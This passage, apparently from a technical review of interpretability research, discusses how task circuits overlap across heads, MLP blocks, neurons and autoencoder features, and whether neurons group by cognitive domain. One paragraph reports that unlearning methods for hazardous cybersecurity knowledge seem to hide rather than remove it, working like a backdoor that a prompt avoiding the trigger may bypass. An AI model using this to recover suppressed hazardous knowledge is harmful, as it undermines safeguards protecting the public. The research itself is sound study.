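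The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. CopyColors asks for the colour of an object described in the prompt, and ARC Easy and ARC Challenge contain science exam questions.

For the multiple-choice tasks, the corrupted prompt has the same options in a different order, so the right answer might move from B to D. Because the science is the same in both prompts, patching between them should pick out the parts of the model that connect the right option to its letter, but it may miss the parts that supply the scientific knowledge.

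### How much of a circuit recurs from one example to the next

A circuit study usually reports one circuit per task. Li and Subramani instead built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, by estimating every unit's effect on the probability of the right answer and keeping the top 10%. The task's consensus circuit then consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. The reuse score measures how much of a typical example's circuit the consensus covers:

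reuse = average over examples of (units in both the example's circuit and the consensus circuit / units in the example's circuit).

If an example's circuit has 70 components and 56 of them are also in the consensus circuit, its reuse is 80%.

They estimated the effects with two methods, attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient. The table gives the results for circuits built from the top 10% of units. Necessity and the specificity gap are averages over the five models and six tasks.

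| Units and method | Median reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Most components that matter for one addition problem also matter for the next. Li and Subramani found that the components appearing in all 1,000 example circuits made up 38.5% of the average example's circuit under EAP-IG. Neuron circuits are hardly consistent at all, and almost no neurons appear in at least 85% of the example circuits.

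High consistency doesn't show that a circuit has much to do with its task. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through its training, using intermediate versions released by its developers. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when the components that appeared in at least 95% of the example circuits made up 44% to 67% of each circuit. It then fell and stayed below about 26% for most of the rest of training. But the model was still close to chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks for most of that time. So early in training, the method found a stable set of components for tasks the model couldn't do.

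### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

The specificity gap is only 0.7 points for components under EAP-IG, so removing the IOI circuit damages addition about as much as removing the addition circuit. The gap for neurons is 29.4 points.

Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56. For neuron circuits, the index almost never exceeds 0.19, except between the two ARC tasks, where it ranges from 0.35 to 0.56. Those two tasks come from the same set of exam questions.

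But the component result is less surprising given that the circuits in the two Gemma models are almost entirely MLP blocks. EAP-IG ranks these blocks so far above attention heads that they make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. Ten per cent of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components is about 24, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits of 24 MLP blocks must therefore share at least 22, for a Jaccard index of at least 22/26, or about 0.85. In one of the Gemma models, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. Zeroing nearly every MLP block would ruin a model's performance on any task, so the gap had little chance of being large.

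This also weakens the necessity scores for those circuits. When a circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks, the two left outside are too few to make up a matching random set.

Circuit size doesn't fully explain the overlap, however. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components (3 to 12 of them), the addition circuit was specific in most models, but no other circuit stood out. In the Llama and Qwen models, attention heads make up at least half of each circuit at 10%, and the gap under EAP-IG is still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. The circuits do share components, although the Gemma figures exaggerate how much.

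Removing a neuron circuit takes out much less of the model than removing a circuit of heads or layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit has 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the model's total, and the ARC Challenge circuit has only about 170. Removing each task's own neuron circuit still eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and between 55% and 72% of its accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks.

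These circuits are only partly task-specific, though, because those four tasks still lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was removed. Their overlap is small but above chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit has about 850 neurons and shares an average of 25 with each of the other circuits, while random sets of the same sizes would share about nine.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the exception, since removing its neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy. One reason may be that a neuron circuit contains only MLP neurons, while GPT-2 uses attention heads to move names around. Comparing components with neurons therefore changes the type of unit as well as its size, so it can't show whether attention heads would also look task-specific if they were divided more finely.

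Li and Subramani found another reason when they repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, so the model was almost certain to get it wrong. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

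The study's most useful result may be that the part of the circuit that does the task's distinctive computation changes with the names in each example. Averaging over many examples will therefore tend to discard that part and keep the part that stays the same, which handles the template.

### The shared core

To see where the damage comes from, Li and Subramani split the units in each pair of component circuits into those in both circuits and those in only one, then removed each group separately. For this experiment they used the strictest consensus, which keeps only units that appear in every example's circuit.

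Removing the shared core did the most damage to every task except addition. Removing the components found in only one task's circuit usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. For Boolean logic, IOI and CopyColors, it did little more harm than removing a random set of components. Li and Subramani suspect that these components are either noise from the attribution method or parts that help with the task but can't support it alone.

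Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so addition does seem to need components that the other tasks can mostly do without. Some of these are probably MLP blocks that matter less for other tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, addition's example circuits contain all 28 MLP blocks, while those for the other tasks contain between 17 and 22 on average. This would fit the greater-than circuit, where MLP blocks do most of the numerical comparison.

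In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. The circuits contain many MLP blocks, but that can't fully account for the overlap. Each circuit includes roughly 16 to 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks, and if these were chosen at random, only about three would appear in all six circuits. So the tasks rely on the same blocks. Li and Subramani think it plausible that these blocks do general work, such as recalling stored knowledge or converting tokens into a more useful form, but they didn't analyze what the blocks do.

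The three attention heads were examined on 16 prompts from each task. Head 10 in layer 4 puts 76% of its attention on the token that marks the start of the text. Interpretability researchers call this an attention sink, and it usually means the head is doing very little on that prompt. Head 18 in layer 15 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. What it attends to changes with the task: 34% of its attention goes to the digits in addition, 47% to "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in IOI. Head 21 in layer 9 falls between these two, and on multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer letters more than about 90% of heads do.

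Head 18 seems to have one general job, picking out the words that define the problem, which differ from prompt to prompt. But the evidence for this comes only from attention patterns, and nobody has yet tested whether later parts of the network use what the head collects in the same way across tasks.

### Shared machinery or a shared method

Li and Subramani's results are a problem for earlier studies that took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani name three such studies, including Merullo and colleagues', which found a 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects. If addition and science questions also share most of their components, then two tasks might overlap simply because every task needs the same basic processing. Comparing only related tasks can't show whether their overlap comes from this basic processing or from a shared algorithm.

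The objection is a good one, but it applies more strongly to some earlier studies than others. Merullo and colleagues' overlap figure excludes MLP blocks, and their two circuits overlapped very little with the greater-than circuit, which we would not expect if general machinery alone explained the overlap. Their repair experiment also tested what the shared heads do. The objection is stronger against Lan and colleagues' arithmetic test, whose only control was random heads. That test needed a comparison with the circuits of unrelated tasks, like the one Li and Subramani made.

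When Li and Subramani count a lack of specificity as a failure of the circuit method, they assume that each task should have its own circuit. They also give the best reply to this objection, which is that training may instead produce general operations that many behaviours can use. A model that can look up a word in its prompt and copy it doesn't have to relearn this for each new kind of question, and in-context learning probably works for a similar reason. If so, the shared core is a finding about the model and worth studying for its own sake.

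Infrastructure that every task needs should appear equally in all tasks, while a reusable operation should appear in the tasks that call for it. Li and Subramani's data contain both patterns. All six tasks use a common core, but under EAP-IG the component circuits of the two ARC tasks overlap most (0.76 to 0.96), and under RelP the CopyColors circuit also overlaps strongly with both ARC circuits (0.46 to 0.86). These three tasks all require the model to choose a letter. Li and Subramani suggest testing whether high reuse on one task predicts how well a model generalizes to related ones.

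### The attribution method matters as much as the task

RelP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of a change differently. An ordinary gradient is the slope at one point, which can be zero even when a neuron is contributing. For example, the activation function in Llama and Qwen models is flat at an input of about −1.28, where its output is −0.28. RelP replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, here 0.22, and treats each head's attention strengths as fixed. EAP-IG addresses the same problem with integrated gradients.

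Both are reasonable approximations, yet they often disagree. Li and Subramani compared the two methods' component circuits for the same task in the same model and found an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore changed a component circuit more than changing the task did. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for one task had an index of 0.16.

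RelP's circuits also tend to lie in later layers than EAP-IG's, and in the Gemma models they include more attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's IOI circuit is 95% MLP blocks, while RelP's is 81% attention heads. RelP's circuit looks more like what earlier work on IOI in GPT-2 would suggest. But removing RelP's component circuits did little more damage than removing random sets of the same make-up, with an average necessity of 0.11. It isn't clear from these results which method is more accurate.

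Neuron circuits are more specific and less consistent than component circuits under both RelP and EAP-IG. But in the two Gemma models, component circuits have specificity gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points with RelP, against 0.4 and 1.1 points with EAP-IG. Whether a Gemma model's components appear task-specific at all therefore depends partly on the attribution method, and an overlap figure means very little unless the method is known.

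### Would a better unit solve the problem?

Circuits of heads and blocks are stable but general, while circuits of neurons are specific but change with each example. Sparse autoencoder features are the leading candidate for a unit whose circuits might be both stable and specific, because researchers designed each feature to represent a single concept.

Li and Subramani tested autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, the one model in their set for which they used public autoencoders. The features behaved much like neurons. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and about zero for components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the features' small advantage over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Using a larger set of features didn't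 help.

Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits, but much of this difference follows from how Li and Subramani defined them. They kept 10% of the model's 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000 per example, but only 10% of the features with a non-zero score, or between about 1,100 and 3,100, so the feature circuits began 8 to 22 times smaller. It is still interesting that so few features have the same effect, though a fair comparison would start from equal numbers. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani cite as a reason not to expect much from features. Arora and colleagues later built a method for tracing whole circuits through MLP neurons.

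The autoencoders' features also failed to explain about half of the variance in the residual stream at one layer, and Li and Subramani kept this unexplained part in place when they removed features. Neither result rules out a better set of features, but the trade-off doesn't seem to come from neurons being an especially bad unit.

The more likely explanation is that "the circuit for addition" combines processing common to nearly every prompt with processing that depends on the particular numbers. Heads and layers do both, while different neurons handle each, and neither size of unit corresponds neatly to the task.

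### Different stages of one capability

A shared head can be important in activation patching because it gathers signals from earlier parts, even if training stored little about the task in the head itself. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies weights between models to distinguish parts that gather signals from parts that store task information in their own weights.

They start with a base model and a version of the same model that further training has made better at following instructions. For a given set of prompts, they compute the average difference in the residual stream with and without the instruction, which gives a direction that represents following it. They then copy one head's or one neuron's weights from the trained model into the base model and measure how close its residual stream moves to that direction:

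effect of a part = (similarity after copying − similarity in the base model) / (similarity in the trained model − similarity in the base model).

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the trained model and 0.3 after copying a part, that part has recovered a quarter of the difference. Copying every neuron separately would take too long, so a gradient estimate similar to attribution patching replaces copying for neurons. Repeating the test with activations in place of weights allows a comparison of the two.

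Parts in the shallow layers seem to carry the instruction in their weights. Attention heads in the middle layers combine these signals, and later modules, which Sun and colleagues describe as instruction-specific, help turn the result into a response. If so, the middle heads could serve many instructions while the parts before and after them differ between instructions, giving high overlap in some layers and low overlap in others. A single overlap figure for the whole model would average the two.

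The method can find only what further training changed, so copying weights won't reveal which parts handle things the base model could already do. The three stages therefore describe how instruction following improves and may leave out much of what a prompt recruits. The method also tests one part at a time, so parts that work only in combination will score low.

### Does a neuron have one job?

The low overlap between neuron circuits suggests that neurons are more specialized than heads or blocks. Whether each neuron has a single meaning is a separate question, which researchers debated for much of late 2026.

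For some years, most of the field thought that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. Anthropic (2023) took this view in its work on autoencoder features because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. A famous neuron in an image model responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped publicize it, now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

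Cammarata's essay gives a more general explanation for such mixtures. As a neuron grows during training, it starts responding to related cases, which can end up far from what it first detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On Cammarata's account, the things a neuron responds to are related within the network, even if a person may find the link hard to see, whereas superposition would put unrelated things in one neuron because they rarely occur together.

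The essay's 90% estimate is rough. Cammarata adds that another 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, but says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. In 2023, a project Cammarata led at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

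Tigges and colleagues ran the experiments behind the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So most of a neuron's effect comes from the rare occasions when it fires strongly. For each neuron, they also traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped these into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons do mix unrelated meanings.

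The sparsity result may not hold as well in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on lost accuracy to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, compared with the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The number needed per token still rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have many more neurons. Two random sets that each contained 21.5% of a model's neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.12, so even unrelated tokens would share a fair number.

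Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one job, those neurons could still serve more than one task. A job such as adding the word "John" is much narrower than a task, and any task could use it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so such a neuron would do the same thing for any prompt that activated it.

Neurons that each do one job would, however, explain Li and Subramani's pattern quite well. If neurons represent narrow concepts, 47 + 63 and 12 + 80 will use many different neurons, so consistency within a task will be low. Overlap between tasks will also be low, because different tasks concern different subjects. The reuse scores fit this explanation too. In Gemma 2 2B, feature reuse was 22% to 29% on IOI and CopyColors, whose prompts follow fixed templates, and 2% to 5% on the ARC questions, which cover many topics.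 On this reading, a prompt recruits neurons mainly for its content, and the task contributes through the wording and format its examples share.

Neuron circuits might overlap even less in larger models. In image models spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata found that a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. If language models behave the same way, their neuron circuits should become more specific and less consistent as they grow. Li and Subramani, who studied models of up to four billion parameters, leave open the opposite possibility, that a large model has room for a stable and distinct circuit for each task. Nobody has yet tested which of these happens.

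According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda worries that even when researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it is hard to be sure of the rest, and that a neuron could play a different role when it fires together with particular others. Shared heads raise the same problem, because a component's role also depends on what the rest of the network does with its output.

### What overlap means for editing a model

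Model editing tries to change one fact or behaviour by altering a small part of a model's weights, often a particular MLP matrix, and assumes that this part is specific to that fact or behaviour. Li and Subramani's component results are evidence against this assumption. If the same MLP blocks support addition, IOI and science questions, then rewriting a whole block's weights to change a fact may affect all of them. They note that earlier studies found that edits tend to affect more than their target, and that knowing where a fact has its causal effect does not reliably show where to edit it. The concern applies less to methods that add a direction to the activations without changing the weights.

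Neurons are a more precise target, and removing them can disable some tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing about 850 neurons eliminated the model's ability to add. Changing one fact is harder. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone who removed the neuron that adds "John" so that a model would forget who John the Ripper is could also damage what it says about the author of the fourth Gospel.

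Training can also change a model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. They compared each model's neurons with those of the original to see how the training had lowered its scores. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the ones that generalized best seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears. If so, the neurons that held the facts are still there, and a prompt that avoids the trigger may recruit them again.

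## Neurons grouped by language, formal, physical and social reasoning

Li and Subramani's neuron circuits rarely overlapped, except for two sets of science questions from the same exams. Six tasks are too few to show whether related tasks generally share neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested this across 46 tasks, using the human brain to decide which tasks should count as related.

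Neuroscientists distinguish several brain networks for different kinds of thinking. One responds to language, and another, the multiple demand network, is active during arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. An intuitive physics network supports predictions about objects, and a theory of mind network supports reasoning about what other people think and feel. Han and colleagues sorted their tasks into four matching domains: 8 language, 20 formal reasoning, 9 physical and 9 social. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the sorting is partly a guess about which network each task would engage.

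### Finding the neurons for each task

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. One arithmetic pair is "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". In a social pair, Ali wins or loses a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. In a physical pair, a flashlight shines on rough charcoal or a shiny knife blade, and the model has to say whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. Han and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a model got both versions right, and dropped a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of pairs (guessing would give 25%).

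They then used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, at the last token before the answer. For each task, they summed the scores over all examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, counting only those that favoured the right answer. This left 1,311 neurons in the smallest model, Mistral Small, and 2,523 in the largest, Mistral Large.

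Like other comparisons of two prompts for the same task, this method misses neurons that have general roles, such as detecting that the prompt is a subtraction problem. It also misses neurons that matter only at earlier words, so it finds the ones that carry the difference between two answers at the end of the prompt.

### Overlap within and across domains

Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. The gap appeared in all six models, with 11.1% to 14.2% within domains and 2.3% to 3.5% across them. The larger models weren't consistently more modular than the smaller ones.

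Formal reasoning has a large influence on the first average because its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Some of those pairs are the same problem written in digits and in words. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average only to about 11.4%, so the gap doesn't depend on formal reasoning's larger share of the pairs.

Han and colleagues also had a clustering algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by their overlap alone, without the domain labels. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree about whether a pair of tasks belongs together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, and here it was 0.78. Because the researchers chose four groups in advance, the result supports the boundaries they drew between domains but doesn't show that four is the natural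 number of groups.

An overlap of 3.0% is far above chance for sets this small. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the model's neurons, would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05%, a sixtieth of what Han and colleagues found. In Mistral Small, two tasks from different domains share about 80 of their 1,311 important neurons, compared with one or two by chance. Two tasks from the same domain share about 260. The important neurons cluster in the middle and late layers, which raises the chance level, but even if they were all in the same half of the model, it would only double.

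The neurons for language tasks overlap least with the rest (1.0%), and those for physical tasks overlap most (4.7%). The prompt format may explain part of the physical figure, since the prompts for seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the social tasks start with two solved examples.

The separation is also much weaker outside the highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. They note that larger sets necessarily overlap more, but at that size chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 2.6%. Most of the extra sharing must come from neurons with smaller effects that several domains use.

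### Disrupting one task's neurons during another

To test whether these neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and changed their activations while the model did a different task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on the other version of the same question, so when the model was solving "132 - 129 =", the neuron would get its value from "130 - 129 =". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

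| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on the domain's other tasks | Points lost on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning also dominates the 25.9-point figure, which drops to about 19 points when the domains are weighted equally. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two kinds of loss wasn't statistically significant.

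The losses are weaker evidence that the model needs these neurons than they seem. Giving a neuron its value from the other version supplies evidence for the wrong answer, which does more damage than withholding the neuron's contribution. Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5 32B with each neuron set to its average activation instead. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The losses across domains were smaller still, at about 0.6 points, so the domains remain distinguishable. But since the loss within physical reasoning was only 1.8 points, the model can evidently do one physical task quite well without the neurons that matter most for another.

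The repeat also avoids a possible flaw in the main test. Swapping neuron values between two versions of a question would miss a language neuron that helped the model read arithmetic, but setting neurons to zero would reveal it. When Han and colleagues set the language neurons to zero, scores in other domains fell by only 0.7 points.

They also asked the same model an open question about how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. Setting the language neurons to zero produced an answer with correct physics but grammatical errors, while setting the physical reasoning neurons to zero produced a grammatical answer with incorrect physics. This is a single example, and it used the top 5% of neurons rather than the top 0.1%.

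### Reasoning or wording

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical questions mention objects and materials, and social questions mention people and feelings, so a model could group the tasks by topic without reasoning about them.

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and can do the language tasks but not the others. It got both versions right on 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones, mostly because it preferred the same answer for both versions. The domains were much less distinct in GPT-2. Tasks within a domain overlapped 2.67 times as much as tasks from different domains, and only 1.57 times as much without the language tasks. They conclude that the grouping appears only when a model can do the tasks.

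The comparison with GPT-2 shows that the datasets don't produce the grouping automatically, but GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest main model. It has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is only 37 per task, and a single shared neuron changes the Jaccard index by more than a percentage point. Testing a large model from early in its training, before it could do the tasks, would separate the effect of ability from that of size.

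They also scored how similar the prompts were for every pair of tasks, using four measures that ranged from shared vocabulary to sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning). Clustering the tasks by these scores matched the four domains much less well than clustering by neurons, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39 at best, compared with 0.78. In a regression that predicted neuron overlap, belonging to the same domain still helped after they accounted for each measure of similarity, but its coefficient was 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Similar meaning therefore seems to account for a fair part of the grouping, though not all of it.

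These controls compare prompts, but the neurons come from the token just before the answer, where a neuron may matter because it promotes a certain kind of word. Arithmetic, number sorting and many of the code tasks end in a number, so neurons that promote numbers would be important in all of them, even if the model reached those numbers in different ways. The same neurons would matter less for tasks with answers such as "bounces" or "ashamed". If most neurons have one narrow function, as Cammarata argues, domains could emerge simply because related tasks have similar answers. Controlling for answer similarity would help settle this.

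### Grammar tasks that share little

Hanna and colleagues had asked a related question in smaller models and found much less evidence of grouping. They compared five "formal" tasks, which concern linguistic form rather than formal reasoning, with five "functional" tasks, which put language to use. The formal tasks cover subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, plurals of invented words, and naming the category that roses belong to. The functional tasks are IOI, Colored Objects, greater-than, tracking which object is in which box, and recalling capital cities.

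If a model had a single language network like the brain's, the five language-form circuits should overlap strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. In five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the median Jaccard index between the edges of two language-form circuits was 0.15. It was 0.11 between two functional circuits, and also 0.11 between circuits from different groups. Most of these overlaps are above chance, but they differ little between groups. The strongest overlaps were between recalling a country's capital and recalling the country from its capital (0.43), and among indirect object identification, Colored Objects and box tracking (0.27 on average).

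The groups may overlap because the functional tasks are written in English and so need grammar too. To check this, Hanna and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on symbolic arithmetic and on repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the language-form circuits, so reading English doesn't explain the overlap.

Every MLP block was in every circuit, and the edges common to all the tasks mostly connected MLP blocks to one another throughout the depth of the model. Removing this "backbone" from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap only fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

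The groups were easier to see when Hanna and colleagues measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of one task's performance another task's circuit can recover. A circuit for one language-form task typically recovered 11% of the performance on another, and a circuit for one functional task typically recovered 14% on another. Across the two groups, the figures were 1% and 5%. Clustering the tasks by this measure put all five language-form tasks together, and the split was clearer when the unit was a whole component or a neuron.

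The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so two circuits can have a low score and still transfer if they share the edges that matter most. Hanna and colleagues prefer faithfulness for this reason, although omitting units that oppose the right answer can inflate faithfulness. In any case, the absolute figures are low, and a circuit that recovers 11% of a task's performance can't really do the task.

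The choice of language tasks may explain much of the remaining difference from Han and colleagues. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven models by finding, for each one, the 1% of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Agreement phenomena shared many units. Pairs of phenomena that tested agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this hat", "these hats") shared 69% of their units, and pairs that tested subject-verb agreement shared 40%. Pairs that tested quantifiers or irregular forms shared 2% to 4%, no more than unrelated phenomena did.

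Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement, and three of those are variants of determiner-noun agreement. Only two of Hanna and colleagues' five language tasks test agreement. Han and colleagues might therefore have found a much looser language group if they had chosen different grammar tasks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models have no general-purpose units for grammar, since no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

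### Language-selective units

A third approach takes its method as well as its categories from neuroscience. To find a person's language network, researchers scan the brain while the person reads sentences and then lists of invented words, and look for the regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words. They treated each entry of the residual stream after each layer as a unit, and kept the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences.

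They ablated these units in ten of the models by setting them to zero. After this, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by writing "fool" over and over, whereas ablating random units left the usual ending intact. Ablating just 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The selected units also responded more to sentences than to equations or code, and predicted activity in the human language network better than small random sets did.

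AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social inference units by contrasting stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the units they found caused the expected kind of impairment in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social inference.

The language result is open to doubt because the search may have picked up the outlier units that Hanna and colleagues warn about. Even rounding the values of such units can ruin a model. AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that removing the language units leaves a model unable to do any task posed in words, so, unlike the brain's language network, these units are not separate from the rest of the model's abilities.

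Model size probably does not explain the mixed reasoning results, although none of the ten models had more than 13 billion parameters. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the reasoning and social tests on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the most selective 1% of units did no significantly greater damage than removing random units. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most harm. Removing the units from the arithmetic contrast also hurt performance on social questions more than removing the units from the social contrast. The models included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, in which Han and colleagues found clear domains, so differences in method must account for much of the disagreement between the two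 studies.

| Study | Unit | How a unit qualifies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | MLP neuron | It carries the difference between two answers | Related tasks share neurons |
| Hanna and colleagues | Mainly edges between components | It has one of the largest estimated effects on the score | Little overlap, some transfer within groups |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Residual-stream entry | It is more active on sentences than on invented words | Language units in every model, mixed results for reasoning |
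| Jamaa and colleagues | Residual-stream entry | It is more active on hard arithmetic or false-belief stories | Selected units no more important than random ones |

A unit can be more active during hard arithmetic without helping to produce the answer, and attribution patching would not pick it out. Residual-stream entries are also poor candidates for specialized units, because every head and MLP block can write to the same entry, whereas an MLP neuron belongs to one block.

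The studies also mean different things by "language units". AlKhamissi and colleagues look for units that respond differently to real text and gibberish, which plausibly include much of what a model needs to read its prompt. Han and colleagues look for neurons that affect grammatical choices, such as "man" or "men". Removing the first set severely impairs every task, while removing the second barely affects the reasoning tasks, and both results can hold in the same model.

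### Whether a domain is a subnetwork

The domain groups don't match the literal reading of the hypothesis, in which each task has its own subnetwork. Disrupting the neurons for one arithmetic task also impairs the others, as expected if related tasks share parts. But the tasks in a domain don't all use a single block of neurons either. Two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons (a Jaccard index of 12.9%). Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur even from one example of a task to the next, and summing scores over all examples hides that variation.

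It seems more accurate to call these neurons domain-selective. A prompt about buoyancy makes a certain population of neurons more likely to matter, and different physical tasks use overlapping parts of it. The population has no sharp boundary, given how much the domains overlap once the sets include 5% of the neurons. Han and colleagues' method also leaves out the general machinery that every task uses, so the 3.0% overlap between domains measures the overlap in their answer-specific neurons and is weak evidence of how much of the whole model two domains share.

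### Why such groups might form

Han and colleagues conclude more broadly that modularity may be a general principle of how intelligent systems organize themselves. They compare brains and language models to bats and birds, which evolved wings separately. If two very different processes arrive at the same arrangement, it probably helps with a problem that both face.

Han and colleagues suggest that neurons in language models specialize to avoid interference between computations. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require deduction, a guess at someone's motive and a sense of how a bullet travels, all at once. Mixing these computations in the same neurons would garble them, and training on one could overwrite another. Specialized brain regions may instead save energy, because a brain uses less when it activates few neurons for each task, but this can't explain specialization in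 a transformer, which does the same arithmetic whichever neurons are active. The interference explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't measure interference, so it remains a hypothesis.

The comparison with wings is also weaker than it looks, because language models learn from text that people wrote. If human writing treats feelings, objects and numbers as separate subjects, a model could pick up those divisions from it, which would partly explain why models resemble brains.

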